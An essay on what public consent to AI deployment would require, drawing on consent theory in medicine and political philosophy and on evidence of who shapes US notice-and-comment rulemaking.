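# Public notice and public consent in AI deployment

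## What would count as public consent

Public consent to AI deployment is permission that a political community gives collectively for companies and public authorities to use AI systems among its members. Deployment is the step at which a developer releases a system to customers or an organisation starts using one for real decisions. Few people take part in that step. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, identify two groups that hold power: the specialists and firms who decide how a system works and where it goes, and the officials, employers or lenders who then use it to make decisions about other people.

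The people an AI system affects are often not its users. Some US judges consult COMPAS, a program that scores the risk a defendant poses, but defendants do not use it themselves. Screening software can reject job applicants who never learn that it exists. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, sees the same kind of power in search engines and social media feeds, because their rankings shape what people can learn about matters such as voting and public health. Even people who avoid these services live under governments chosen partly by voters who rely on them. Transformative AI, meaning AI whose effects on work, security and politics would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution, would affect everyone, whether or not they used it.

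Governments and AI companies tell the public about AI deployment mainly through three devices, none of which was created to ask permission. In notice-and-comment rulemaking, a US agency publishes a proposed rule, takes written comments and answers the significant ones in the final rule. Congress wrote this procedure into law in 1946 so that agencies would hear from the people they regulate before binding them. Terms of service are a standard contract that users accept by clicking or simply by using a product. Companies write them to set each side's rights and limit their own liability. In a system card, a developer describes a model's abilities, tests, risks and safeguards, usually at release. System cards grew out of the shorter "model cards" that machine-learning researchers proposed in 2019 so that people choosing a model would know what it was suited for. Each device gives notice, which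 means it makes information available to the people affected, whether or not they read it or can act on it.

### Consent as an act

Consent is an act by which someone permits what would otherwise wrong them or lack authority over them. Surgery, for example, would be assault without the patient's consent. According to the web summary *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that a person consents by behaving in a way that they believe will change another's "normative situation" (what the other may or must do) and will do so because they believe it, and that onlookers will understand in the same way.

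Raz uses an example to distinguish consent from notice. A sign informs everyone who enters a park that they must keep certain rules. A visitor reads it and walks in to enjoy the park. She has had notice, but she has not consented, because she did not enter in order to take on an obligation. She may still have good reason to keep off the flower beds, but that reason has to come from somewhere else, perhaps from the authority of the council that runs the park.

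Refusal has moral force too. Estlund (2007) observes in *Democratic Authority* that if one person does not consent to another's touch, the other may not touch them. A procedure that lets people agree but not refuse therefore leaves out part of what consent does.

Medicine has worked out the details further than any other field, partly because of what doctors did without consent. The Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments on prisoners, made the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* recounts. The bioethicists Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, found wide agreement among later writers on five elements: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and the consent itself. Competence works as a gate, sorting the people whom a doctor should ask from those for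 whom someone else must decide. A political community has its own gate in the rules on who may vote, so competence can drop off the list here. Two other matters need separate entries, because a person can face no threat at all and still have nowhere else to go, or can agree freely to something that they can never undo. That leaves six conditions:

- Disclosure: whoever seeks consent explains what they propose, with its risks and the alternatives.
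- Understanding: the person asked grasps what they are agreeing to.
- Voluntariness: nobody coerces or manipulates them.
- A real option to refuse: they can say no without losing something they cannot reasonably do without.
- An identifiable act: they do something, at a particular time, that they and others recognise as agreeing.
- The ability to withdraw: they can change their mind later, and the change has an effect.

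Faden and Beauchamp invented a case that illustrates the conditions. Carol and Martie are nineteen-year-old identical twins. Martie, who was born with only one kidney, is seriously injured in a car accident and urgently needs a transplant. Carol has expected for years that this might happen. She discusses it in detail with the transplant team and with friends, and agrees to give a kidney. She has the information, understands it and acts on her own judgement. Refusing would have been painful because of the accident and her love for her sister, but nobody used that pain to pressure her. She can change her mind until the operation, but not afterwards. When an act is irreversible, consent can be withdrawn only beforehand, so more depends on the other five conditions.

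### Authorisation and paperwork

Later in the story, Carol's parents return from Nepal, furious, and sue the hospital. In their state, patients must be twenty-one to consent to surgery, so legally the surgeons operated on a minor without permission.

Faden and Beauchamp draw from this a distinction between two senses of informed consent. The first is autonomous authorisation, in which a person with substantial understanding, and substantially free of control by others, intentionally authorises a professional to do something. Carol did this. The second, which they call effective consent, is consent that satisfies the rules of the institution concerned. Carol's agreement did not meet those rules because of her age.

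Authorising also requires more than going along. Faden and Beauchamp imagine a patient, John, who submits to a treatment plan because the doctor has ordered it, much as a child submits to a headteacher's punishment. John has assented, but he has not used any authority of his own to give permission. To authorise something, a person must knowingly take on some responsibility for what follows and give someone else the right to act. A patient can autonomously authorise a doctor to make every later decision, which matters for politics because voters do something similar.

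Consent can also be legally valid without being informed. Under a North Carolina statute that Faden and Beauchamp describe, a signed form was valid if a reasonable person would have understood what it disclosed, even if the actual patient did not. If the doctor had disclosed nothing, the consent was still valid if a reasonable person would have agreed after a proper explanation. In a 1976 abortion case, the US Supreme Court defined informed consent as "the giving of information to the patient", which reduces consent to notice. Faden and Beauchamp reply that informed consent does not even require disclosure. A surgeon who needs an operation that she performs every week can give well-informed consent without anyone telling her anything.

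They think institutions drift towards the paperwork because a hospital or a court can check what a doctor disclosed far more easily than what a patient took in. They accept that institutions need rules, and that cost and efficiency may justify rules that fall short of the ideal, but they put the burden of proof on whoever defends the shortfall. They consider one set of rules better than another, other things being equal, if it yields more autonomous authorisations, rejects fewer genuine ones (like Carol's) and lets through fewer sham ones. *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent*, a 2011 article in the *Kennedy Institute of Ethics Journal*, challenges autonomous authorisation as the standard for clinical research and proposes fair dealings between the parties instead. Even on that view, a signature is not enough by itself, since the dealings behind it have to be fair.

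Faden and Beauchamp confined their analysis to medicine and research. They knew that social contract theories use a related idea, in which the people authorise a sovereign, but did not think any document about informed consent had used "consent" in so broad a sense. Applying the six conditions to a whole public therefore requires further argument.

### From one person to a public

Stone and Mittelstadt explain why the simplest approach, asking each affected person for consent, rarely works for AI systems that make decisions about people. Firms keep the systems proprietary, and the people affected often do not know that one is in use, so they cannot consent to it. When they do know, much of the public may never understand the system well enough to give meaningful consent. People also have few alternatives. A defendant cannot choose another court, every lender in a market may use similar software,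 and a school without algorithmic admissions may be too far away. People with little money have the fewest alternatives, so they would be the most likely to be subject to systems that fail a standard of individual consent. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that individual consent can justify little beyond low-stakes uses that people can reasonably choose to go without.

Political philosophers faced the same difficulty three centuries ago when they asked what gives a government authority over people who never agreed to it. In the *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke (1690) held that only a person's own consent can subject them to any earthly power, and that a father's promise cannot bind his children, so each generation has to consent for itself. Since few people ever consent expressly, Locke turned to tacit consent. He argued that anyone who owns land in a government's territory, lodges there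 for a week or is even "barely travelling freely on the highway" tacitly agrees to obey its laws for as long as they do so. Someone who had consented only tacitly could withdraw by selling their property and leaving, whereas express consent was permanent.

Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that people can consent to something only if they suppose it depends on their choice, and that people born under a government generally don't suppose this. Nor can a poor peasant easily leave his country when he knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages. To say that he chooses to stay, Hume wrote, is like saying that a man consents to a ship's master by remaining on the ship, "though he was carried on board while asleep" and could leave only by jumping into the ocean. The man's situation fails nearly all of the six conditions, since nobody told him anything, he did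 nothing that anyone could take for agreement, and he could not refuse without drowning.

Hume called consent "the best and most sacred" foundation of government and complained only that it had hardly ever existed. Even in the English Revolution of 1688, the consent theorists' favorite example, by his count a majority of seven hundred decided for nearly ten million. He thought the nearest thing to real tacit consent was a foreigner settling in a country whose ruler and laws he already knew. Someone who reads up on a chatbot and then subscribes resembles that foreigner, but someone whose court, employer and bank have all adopted AI in the same few years is closer to Hume's man on the ship, who was carried aboard asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea.

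Estlund strengthens the objection by arguing that if enjoying benefits counted as consent, a person could consent without realising it. They would then have no control over whether they came under an authority, and requiring consent was meant to give them that control.

Silence can still count as consent in some cases. The philosopher John Simmons gave the example of a chairperson who asks whether anyone objects to moving next week's meeting from Thursday to Tuesday. If nobody speaks, everyone is bound by the change. Simmons set conditions for such cases, which the student association IAPSS, Edward and Ward, in *Consent and Voting*, quote or paraphrase between them: people must know that consent is in question, they must have a reasonable period and a reasonably easy way to object, and objecting must not have severe consequences for them. *Tacit Consent and Political Legitimacy* (Cíbik 2022)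 tries to rescue tacit consent by defining it as the absence of active dissent rather than as residence. This improves on inferring consent from travel on a highway, but Simmons's conditions still apply. If people have never heard of a system, their failure to protest against it shows nothing about their wishes.

Almost nobody has consented to their government as Carol consented to surgery. Yet most people think that an elected government may tax those who voted against it. Locke argued that anyone who joins a political community thereby agrees to go along with the majority, but that leaves the question of whether people agreed to join. Later philosophers have mostly looked for an explanation that does not need each person's agreement. One such explanation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Thomas Christiano, starts from equality. People disagree about what is just,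 and a vote gives each of them the same say. On this view, a citizen who dodges a properly enacted tax because she thinks it unjust claims a greater say than her neighbours, and so treats them as her inferiors.

Estlund doubts that fairness alone makes a vote binding. A coin toss is perfectly fair, since no one can influence it more than anyone else, but nobody would accept laws made that way. He thinks people also expect a vote that follows open discussion to do better than chance. When a jury acquits, neighbours who are sure of the defendant's guilt still have no right to punish him. The verdict binds them even if it is wrong, partly because trials with evidence and cross-examination tend to get things right, and Estlund thinks an election binds the losers in a similar way. He denies that knowledge alone gives anyone this kind of authority. He asks anyone who claims to rule by expertise,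 "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" The question applies equally to AI developers, who know more about their models than the public does.

All these accounts set limits on democratic authority. For Christiano, an assembly weakens its claim to obedience when it violates the equal standing of citizens. A society in which the same minority loses every vote also weakens its claim to obedience, at least from that minority, even if the majority means well.

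Public consent, on this account, is permission given through a procedure that members of the public have reason to accept as representing them. It does not require unanimity. The six conditions still apply, but to the procedure. Disclosure must reach the people at large, or those they have chosen to act for them, before the decision. Enough of them must understand what is at stake for the result to express a judgement, and nobody should be able to bribe or frighten them into agreeing. A refusal must be able to stop or change the deployment. Consent must be given in a datable act, such as a vote or the passage of a statute. A later decision must be able to reverse the first while reversal is still possible. Philosophers have also proposed hypothetical consent (what people would agree to under ideal conditions) and normative consent (what they would be wrong to refuse), but neither is an act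 that a public performs.

Such permission can be general, as Stone and Mittelstadt illustrate with insurance. A legislature authorises insurers to do business, sets capital requirements and forbids discrimination, but leaves each premium to the company. They want existing legislatures and regulators to treat automated systems the same way. They do not think every AI system needs new permission. An employer already has lawful power to hire, and may keep it when it buys new software. They are concerned with new relations of power, such as the one that arose when COMPAS gave its developer, a private company, influence over who stays in jail before trial. How much of AI deployment creates such new relations is disputed.

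### Legitimacy and acceptance

Legitimacy is a wider idea than consent, and the word has two easily confused senses. In the normative sense, power is legitimate when its holders exercise it rightfully. In the sociological sense, which goes back to Max Weber, power is legitimate when the people subject to it believe it is rightful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), Weber's account left out normative standards. He wanted to explain why some regimes are more stable than others, and belief in their legitimacy explains much of the difference.

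Abiri uses the sociological sense and argues that AI regulators should aim for it directly. Even a system that performs well and benevolently can provoke a revolt if people cannot see who made its rules or by what right. Abiri's evidence is social media, where platforms greatly expanded access to speech, but the public came to resent a handful of companies deciding who would be heard.

Stone and Mittelstadt think that much writing on automated systems goes wrong by considering only whether people believe a system is legitimate. Someone who calls police facial recognition illegitimate is making a claim about the practice itself, so a survey showing that most people are comfortable with it would not refute them. Public belief often matches actual legitimacy, but Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron all had excellent reputations until their misconduct came out. Stone and Mittelstadt expect the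 gap to be wider for automated systems, because the systems look objective, firms keep the details secret, and people stop questioning an institution once it is part of daily life. The last reason is a problem for anyone who treats the popularity of AI products as a mandate. If habit lowers scrutiny, wide use will produce acceptance whether or not anyone had the right to deploy the products.

Abiri cites a study by Fu, Xu and Zhang, which found that the bare forms of legality, without rights guarantees or independent courts, made respondents in China see government policies, including online censorship, as more legitimate. Signs of fair treatment, such as being heard, had a larger effect. Abiri takes this as a reason to put AI under legal forms, but warns of "legitimacy-washing", in which companies hold consultations that give nobody a voice. The finding is at least as good a reason not to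 treat perceived legitimacy as proof of consent, since perceived legitimacy rose without the institutions through which people could have refused.

Following the philosopher Seth Lazar, Stone and Mittelstadt also separate the question of who may hold a power from the question of how they should use it and for what ends. Even if you would manage a friend's money better than your friend does, that doesn't give you the right to manage it. In the same way, a model that passes every safety test and treats everyone fairly meets standards for how its makers use their power, but that doesn't settle what entitles them to hold it. Abiri makes a similar point about Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions on what to remove. Abiri argues that the board can lend legitimacy to how Meta moderates speech, but not to Meta's having that power over speech.

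To close that gap, Abiri proposes three principles. Integration places the rules for AI in institutions a community already recognises as speaking for it, such as legislatures, agencies or supervised industry codes. Familiarity requires plain rulebooks and published reasons, in forms people already know how to use, so that an ordinary person can find the rules and foresee how they will work. Contestation gives anyone affected by a significant decision a way to challenge it, an impartial review by a known deadline, and a remedy.

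The principles cover the six conditions unevenly. Familiarity supports disclosure and understanding. Integration comes closest to actual consent, because a legislature adopts rules in a specific act on a known date, and Abiri proposes that those rules define "exclusion zones", which are refusals written down in advance. Contestation is weaker than a power to withdraw. It starts after the system is running, and a successful appeal corrects one decision or, at best, one rule, while taking the system out of service requires someone with the authority to stop it.

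## How notice-and-comment rulemaking works, and whose comments change the rule

Notice-and-comment rulemaking comes closest of the three devices to asking the public a question, and a court can strike down a rule if the agency skips a step. Much of American law takes its final shape this way. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010 to re-regulate the financial system after the 2008 crash, but *Why Study Public Participation in Bureaucratic Policymaking* points out that the Act's effects were largely unknown until agencies wrote the regulations under it.

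### From draft to final rule

The procedure comes from section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that governs how federal agencies make decisions. An agency can use the procedure only within the powers Congress has granted it, so commenters mostly argue over how the agency should use those powers.

Long before an agency publishes a proposed rule, its staff collect data, meet trade associations and circulate drafts. Wagner, Barnes and Peters explain in *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011) that the agency generally has to keep a public record of private contacts only after it publishes the proposal, so until then staff can talk to whomever they like without recording it.

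The agency then publishes the proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and opens a comment period, often of thirty or sixty days. Staff read the comments, revise the draft if they see reason to, and publish the final rule with a preamble that answers the significant comments. Anyone who believes the agency broke the procedure can go to court. An agency that later wants to change or repeal the rule has to repeat the same steps, as Hart-Curran and Kranz explain in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (2026).

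Judges have limited what a comment can achieve by requiring the final rule to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal. Otherwise, people would have had no chance to comment on what the agency adopted. An agency that accepts a fundamental objection may therefore have to publish a new proposal and take comments again. Wagner and colleagues point out that this has a perverse effect, because staff can trim a requirement at once, since that seldom surprises anyone, but rethinking the rule requires a second round of comments. Staff may find it quicker to reject the objection and risk a lawsuit. Agencies respond by trying to settle the rule before they propose it, or, as one senior agency lawyer put it, to "get it right the first time".

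Filing a comment also helps preserve the right to raise an objection in court. In a 2004 case about an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) air pollution rule, judges refused to hear several objections from public interest groups because the groups had not filed written comments. The groups had tried to rely on a state's comments, but the judges thought those were too vague to have warned the agency of the objections.

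Bargaining can continue after the final rule, again mostly out of public view. Companies and campaign groups can ask the agency to reconsider or can sue, and many suits end in a private settlement. Wagner and colleagues cite an EPA rule on wood preserving that Cary Coglianese, a scholar of regulation, traced from start to finish. The rule drew comments from 267 individuals and groups, but only three groups went to court. Greenpeace and the Environmental Defense Fund won points during the comment period but stayed out of the litigation, where the remaining parties undid some of those gains.

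### Which comments an agency must answer

The Act requires agencies to consider comments but does not specify which ones they must answer. Courts worked that out in the 1970s and 1980s.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed requiring processors to heat hot-smoked fish to a set temperature for a set time to prevent botulism. Commenters objected that so much heat would ruin some kinds of fish, and that the agency could address the danger species by species. The FDA adopted the rule without answering them or disclosing the research behind it. In *United States v. Nova Scotia Food Products* (1977), a federal appeals court refused to enforce the rule against a company that smoked whitefish. The judges held that an agency must respond when a comment raises a question on which the decision depends.

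A year later, in *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, the Supreme Court limited the procedures that courts can require of agencies. Environmentalists had challenged a rule on how regulators should weigh the hazards of nuclear waste when they license reactors, and a lower court had found the rulemaking procedure inadequate. The justices reversed, holding that Congress had chosen the procedure in section 553 and that judges may not demand more, such as cross-examination of the agency's experts. They also required commenters to state an objection clearly enough, and show well enough why it matters, for the agency to deal with it.

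In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court reviewed the repeal of a rule requiring carmakers to fit new cars with airbags or automatic seat belts. Federal regulators had dropped the rule after Ronald Reagan became president, reasoning that it would save few lives because most carmakers would choose automatic belts that owners could detach. The Court held the repeal unlawful because the agency had never considered simply requiring airbags. A decision is normally arbitrary, the justices wrote, if the agency "entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem". The majority did not treat the election as a reason for the change, but four justices, in a separate opinion by William Rehnquist, thought it was a perfectly reasonable ground for an agency to look again at the costs and benefits of its rules.

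These cases explain why one technical objection can constrain an agency more than ten thousand statements of preference. For example, when the EPA limits toxic air pollution from existing plants, the Clean Air Act requires it to start from the emissions of the best-performing 12 percent in each industry. If a boatbuilders' association shows that the EPA measured one of those plants wrongly, the limit may be wrong, and a court may well send the rule back if the agency ignores the point. Ten thousand comments asking for cleaner air or cheaper boats would not change the calculation, and the EPA can answer them all in one paragraph by explaining that it has to follow the statute.

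In *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, Holm and Goodwin (2025) of the Center for Progressive Reform, a think tank that favours stronger regulation, argue that under this doctrine judges generally fault agencies only for ignoring the kinds of argument that well-resourced organisations make, especially technical ones. Agency staff therefore have little reason to seek out anything else. Holm and Goodwin expect *Ohio v. EPA* (2024) to make this worse. In that case, five justices halted an air pollution rule because the EPA had probably not adequately answered one comment, while the dissenters doubted that anyone had raised the point. Holm and Goodwin predict that companies will now put every objection they can think of into their comments, hoping the agency will miss one.

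### Rules made without comment

Section 553 does not cover military and foreign affairs, or matters of agency management, public property, loans, grants, benefits and contracts. It also exempts from notice and comment interpretive rules and general statements of policy, usually called guidance, and rules about an agency's own organisation and procedure. The contracts exception is relevant to AI because an agency that buys an AI system can set the terms in the purchase contract without inviting public comment.

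An agency can also skip the procedure for "good cause" if it finds that notice and comment would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". The Justice Department's 1947 manual on the Act gave the example of an air crash investigation that shows a new safety rule is needed immediately. Courts likewise treat the exception as essentially an emergency procedure.

Agencies can issue an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately and is open to public comment afterwards. The agency is then supposed to answer the comments and issue a permanent version, but research cited by Hart-Curran and Kranz found that agencies had not done so for about 60 percent of the interim rules published since the early 1990s.

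A direct final rule resembles John Simmons's meeting, where a new date binds everyone because nobody objects to it. The agency publishes a rule that it considers uncontroversial and sets a date for it to take effect. If anyone sends an adverse comment, the agency should withdraw the rule and start an ordinary proceeding. In principle, this gives an individual more power than any other form of rulemaking, since one objection is enough. But it doesn't meet Simmons's conditions, because people have to know that their silence counts, and Holm and Goodwin remark that ordinary Americans do not read the Federal Register. Agencies can also use direct final rules for controversial changes. In August 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, ruled for several states against a direct final rule on cooking appliances, including gas stoves, that the Energy Department had issued under President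 Biden. The judges concluded that the administration had tried to avoid a public controversy.

The second Trump administration has used the exceptions more broadly. Since 1971 the Department of Health and Human Services had invited comment even on rules about grants and benefits, where the Act did not require it. In March 2025 it abandoned that policy as costly and inflexible. In December 2025 the Justice Department relied on the exception for grants to rewrite its civil rights regulations without inviting comment before or after. The old regulations prohibited recipients of federal money from using practices with discriminatory effects, and the new ones prohibit only intentional discrimination. Hart-Curran and Kranz doubt that an exception about administering grants covers a change in what counts as discrimination.

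In the White House's *Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations* (April 2025), President Trump told agencies to repeal "facially unlawful" regulations without notice and comment wherever the good-cause exception allowed it, starting with those that conflicted with ten named Supreme Court decisions. He argued that keeping an unlawful rule in force is contrary to the public interest, and that comment is unnecessary when a Supreme Court ruling requires the repeal.

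Repealing a final rule ordinarily requires notice and comment, just as making one does, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking*. Agencies have long skipped comment when they had no choice, for example after Congress vetoed a rule or a court struck one down. The president's instruction extends that reasoning to cases where the agency itself decides that a rule is unlawful. Lawyers often disagree about whether a rule is unlawful, and commenters could have told the agency that it had misread a ruling.

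It is easier to establish how often agencies have skipped the procedure than how often they have relied on the April instruction. *Access Denied* (2025), by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group opposed to the repeals, examined 591 final rules that six agencies issued between 20 January and 31 July 2025. It found that the agencies bypassed standard notice and comment for 182 of them, or 31 percent. They cited good cause for nearly two-thirds of the 182 and gave no reason for a quarter. For more than half, they did not allow comments even afterwards.

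The share alone does not show a break with the past. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported in 2012 that agencies had published about 35 percent of major rules between 2003 and 2010 without a proposal. Hart-Curran and Kranz are more concerned that the administration uses the exceptions to undo existing rules quickly. The cases also vary. The Union of Concerned Scientists objects that the Department of Transportation repealed a rule on tracking greenhouse gases from road traffic without taking comments, although it had received nearly 40,000 when making the rule. But a federal court in Texas had already struck the rule down in 2024, so the repeal was closer to a traditional use of the exceptions than the group acknowledges.

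Courts have rejected several attempts to avoid public comment, though none of these rulings relied on the April 2025 theory about unlawful rules. In early 2026 the Justice Department changed how immigrants can appeal against removal orders and called the change a matter of internal procedure. A federal judge in Washington threw out the parts of the rule that would have made many people routinely lose their appeals. The judge also rejected the government's foreign affairs argument because it would exempt almost any immigration rule from comment. The government has appealed. In June 2026 a judge in Massachusetts struck down a $100,000 fee for H-1B visas, which employers use to hire skilled foreign workers, partly because the public had had no chance to comment. Another federal court had upheld the fee (The Regulatory Review, 2026). In August a court set aside a notice of federal housing funds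 because a separate statute required public comment on it (*Notice of Ruling*, 2026).

A win in court can come too late because many of these rules take effect the day the agency publishes them. By the time a judge reviews one, a company may already have benefited from a longer deadline, or a project may have lost the certainty it needed.

### Who comments, and who gets changes

When an agency does run the whole procedure, businesses supply most of the detailed comments and seem to get most of the changes. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) examined almost 1,700 comments on more than thirty transport and labour rules from 1994 to 2001, and compared what each kind of commenter asked for with how the final rule differed from the proposal. Businesses sent over 57 percent of the comments and public interest groups sent 6 percent. The final rules tended to move in the direction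 that business commenters wanted, and did not appear to move towards what anyone else wanted. Most of these rules attracted little public attention, so the result describes routine rulemaking better than it describes the few rules that make the news.

Wagner and colleagues studied what happens before the comment period for ninety EPA rules on toxic air pollution, nearly the complete set, each covering a different industry. Law students sorted every contact recorded in the agency's files by date, type and sender. On average, the EPA had 178 contacts with outsiders about each rule before it published a proposal. Industry accounted for about 170 of them, roughly half in reply to formal requests for information and the rest informal. State regulators had nine, and public interest groups fewer than one.

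The comment period was almost as unbalanced. Industry commented on all ninety rules, averaging thirty-five comments on each. Public interest groups commented on fewer than half and averaged 2.4. To measure influence, the researchers coded the changes the EPA described in its preambles. Commenters raised about twenty-two significant issues per rule, and the agency made changes on thirteen. Of these changes, 83 percent weakened the rule. The EPA also rejected more than half of the requests to strengthen a rule but only about a third of the requests to weaken one.

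These figures need some caution. The preambles rarely name commenters, so Wagner and colleagues assumed that industry had asked for every weakening change and public interest groups for every strengthening one. The students sometimes disagreed about how to code a change, especially among the few that favoured public interest groups, and they could not reliably tell large changes from small ones. Wagner and colleagues also consider whether the EPA proposes strict rules because it expects industry to bargain them down, in which case a weakened rule might be roughly what the agency wanted. None of this affects the imbalance in contacts, because the students counted those from entries in the EPA's own files, and former EPA employees told the researchers that staff had logged contacts regardless of who made them.

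E. Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the EPA, wrote that notice and comment is to public participation "as Japanese Kabuki theatre is to human passions". In his experience the real exchange took place earlier, in meetings with trade associations and in ideas that officials floated in speeches. Much of this early contact has an innocent reason, which is that the EPA can't write sensible limits for coke ovens without learning how they work from the people who run them. One EPA official told Coglianese that without early help from industry the agency would write "rules that are ridiculous".

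Courts had ordered the EPA to issue sixty-six of the ninety rules by a deadline, after lawsuits that Wagner and colleagues think came mostly or entirely from public interest groups. The suits cost little and almost always succeeded, and they led to limits on pollution that large plants had previously emitted almost without regulation. They influenced when the rules appeared but not what was in them. Wagner and colleagues suspect that the time pressure may even have made the EPA more dependent on industry for information.

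Business interests differ, and the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his co-authors have studied how the organisations that comment differ in wealth. The Regulatory Review's *When Money Talks, Agencies Listen* summarises their study of more than 260,000 comments on over 800 regulatory actions by seven agencies under the Dodd-Frank Act. An earlier version, Carpenter (2022), mentions over 6,000 organisations. The researchers combined the comments with data on each organisation's assets and political spending, and checked which comments had contributed wording to the final rule.

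Wealthier organisations commented more often, even among organisations of the same type, and their comments were more technical. Companies worth over $10 billion used around 1,000 technical terms, compared with about 100 for smaller companies. Each legal citation in a comment was associated with about fourteen more of the comment's words appearing in the final rule. Carpenter's team concluded that this kind of skill explains much of the advantage that wealth brings. Matching wording is imperfect evidence of influence, because an agency can repeat a commenter's phrase in the preamble to reject the point.

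Investors seem to think that banks profit from commenting on proposed rules. According to *Lobbying with Lawyers*, when the Federal Reserve announced rules, shares in banks that had commented did better than shares in other banks, a difference worth about $7 billion since Dodd-Frank. Banks that stand to gain from a rule may be more likely to comment on it, but a closer look at two of the rules, on banks' own trading and on debit card fees, suggested that the gains came from changes that comments had prompted.

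Some studies point the other way. A 2020 study by Steven Rashin, who later joined Carpenter's team, examined thousands of comments on Securities and Exchange Commission rules and found no link between a commenter's resources and its success in getting changes. Maraam Dwidar's 2021 work on coalitions suggests that groups representing disadvantaged people can curb the influence of business by commenting jointly with organisations unlike themselves. Only certain coalitions seemed to have this effect, and having more resources was one of the things that helped. Coglianese found that national environmental groups took part in 44 percent of the twenty-five most significant EPA rules of 1989 to 1991, while businesses took part in 96 percent. The evidence is consistent with an agency that responds to good information from anyone, although good information is expensive to produce.

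### Technical argument and personal experience

Holm and Goodwin examined what different commenters argue, using a distinction from the political scientists Bruce Williams and Albert Matheny. Managerial arguments rely on technical expertise, such as engineering data or an economic model. Pluralist arguments concern the balance between competing interests. Communitarian arguments start from the history and daily life of a particular place, and often take the form of a story.

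The researchers collected all 88,925 comments on five climate and energy rules. Two concerned gas projects and electricity transmission, two concerned furnaces and washing machines, and the fifth, which the Transportation Department repealed in 2025, concerned tracking greenhouse gases from traffic. To find which topics each comment raised, they built a dictionary of technical terms, starting from experts' suggestions and dropping words that turned out to mean something else in context.

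Individuals sent about 98 percent of the comments, but the vast majority were copies of fewer than ten templates, and most dealt only with climate change. Organisations sent long, detailed technical comments. Large ones, such as the American Gas Association and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, covered almost every topic, partly to prepare for a later lawsuit. Smaller ones tended to pick a single issue and sign joint letters. Holm and Goodwin rarely found communitarian arguments, and those they did find came from individuals.

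Al Tillson began his comment on the traffic rule by saying that he had commuted by bicycle for over forty years in five metropolitan areas. Cycling had kept him fit and solvent as a graduate student, he wrote, but drivers had made it harder since the pandemic. The rest of his comment was a form letter about emissions targets, probably supplied by a campaign group. Holm and Goodwin think such letters do people a disservice by having them repeat a thin version of the managerial argument, when the agency could have learned more from what they knew themselves.

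Holm and Goodwin studied only five rules, all from one field under one president, and did not choose them to be representative. A dictionary of technical terms also detects managerial argument far better than stories. Still, their findings fit those of Wagner's and Carpenter's teams. The law allows agencies to respond briefly to most of the comments that individuals send in bulk. This does not settle how much weight mass comment campaigns carry.

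Agencies can make better use of personal experience when they want to. The Federal Trade Commission began the preamble to its 2024 ban on noncompete clauses, which stop employees from moving to a rival, with fifteen stories from workers' comments. A federal court in Texas set the ban aside before it took effect, mainly because it held that the commission had no authority to issue it. The stories were good evidence of harm, but they had no bearing on that legal question.

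Holm and Goodwin would like agencies to hire people trained in community organising, and courts to hold agencies responsible for ignoring experience as well as data. They are less hopeful about giving ordinary commenters technical help, because industry could respond by sending even more comments. Carpenter's team, by contrast, thinks legal and technical support for poorer organisations is worth trying. Either reform would give agencies better information from more people, but the agencies would still make the decisions.

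### What the defence of rulemaking concedes

Defenders of rulemaking can accept most of this evidence because they do not think the procedure exists to count votes. The government report that made the case for the 1946 Act called participation essential for agencies "to inform themselves and to afford adequate safeguards to private interests". On that view, a comment is useful if it gives the agency information, and a thousand identical comments provide little more information than one.

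Bernstein, Staszewski and Wagner, in *Sidelining the Public* (2026), offer the fullest recent defence of the process. Wagner also documented the imbalance in the air pollution rules. They argue that agencies are better equipped to hear the public than Congress, which Americans tend to think of as the institution closest to the people. Members of Congress have few formal duties to respond to anyone, and lobbyists can approach them in private. An agency has to publish its plan, take comments from anyone and give reasons that a judge can examine. They hold that a legitimate government must take account of the people it governs and justify coercion to them. They admit that rising costs have tilted the process towards well-financed participants, and they blame Congress, presidents and courts for much of it.

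The requirement to give reasons is a good argument for keeping the procedure. Reasons help people challenge bad decisions, and having to give them probably prevents some. After the State Farm decision, for example, the carmakers' regulator had to reconsider airbags. By Estlund's reasoning about juries, the procedure might also give an agency some authority.

But the agency's duty to give reasons does not require it to get the public's permission. Bernstein and colleagues describe an agency that considers comments and explains its reasoning, then makes the decision itself. It may adopt a rule that every commenter opposed, provided that Congress gave it the power and it answers the significant objections. Of the six conditions, the procedure does well on disclosure, at least for people who follow the Federal Register or belong to a group that does. It does less well on understanding, because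 most rules are so technical. It gives people no way to refuse a rule. It also includes no act of agreement, because a comment in favour only gives the agency information, and someone who doesn't comment may never have heard of the rule. A person who changes their mind can petition the agency for a new rule, but the agency decides whether to grant the petition.

If the public has consented to an agency's rule, it did so through Congress, which passed the statute behind the rule on a known date and can amend it. Stone and Mittelstadt had this kind of general permission in mind when they described how legislatures authorise insurers. The less specific the statute, the weaker the permission. A decades-old law that tells an agency to protect consumers is little evidence of whether voters would want the agency to approve, restrict or ignore a technology that did not exist when the law was passed.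 Bernstein and colleagues would add that Congress is not very good at finding out what people want, which weakens the permission at its source.

Much of AI deployment never goes through notice and comment, because Section 553 applies only to rules made by federal agencies. A company's release of a model, even to hundreds of millions of people, is not a rule, so the public has nothing to comment on unless an agency proposes one.

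## Mass, false and machine-written comments

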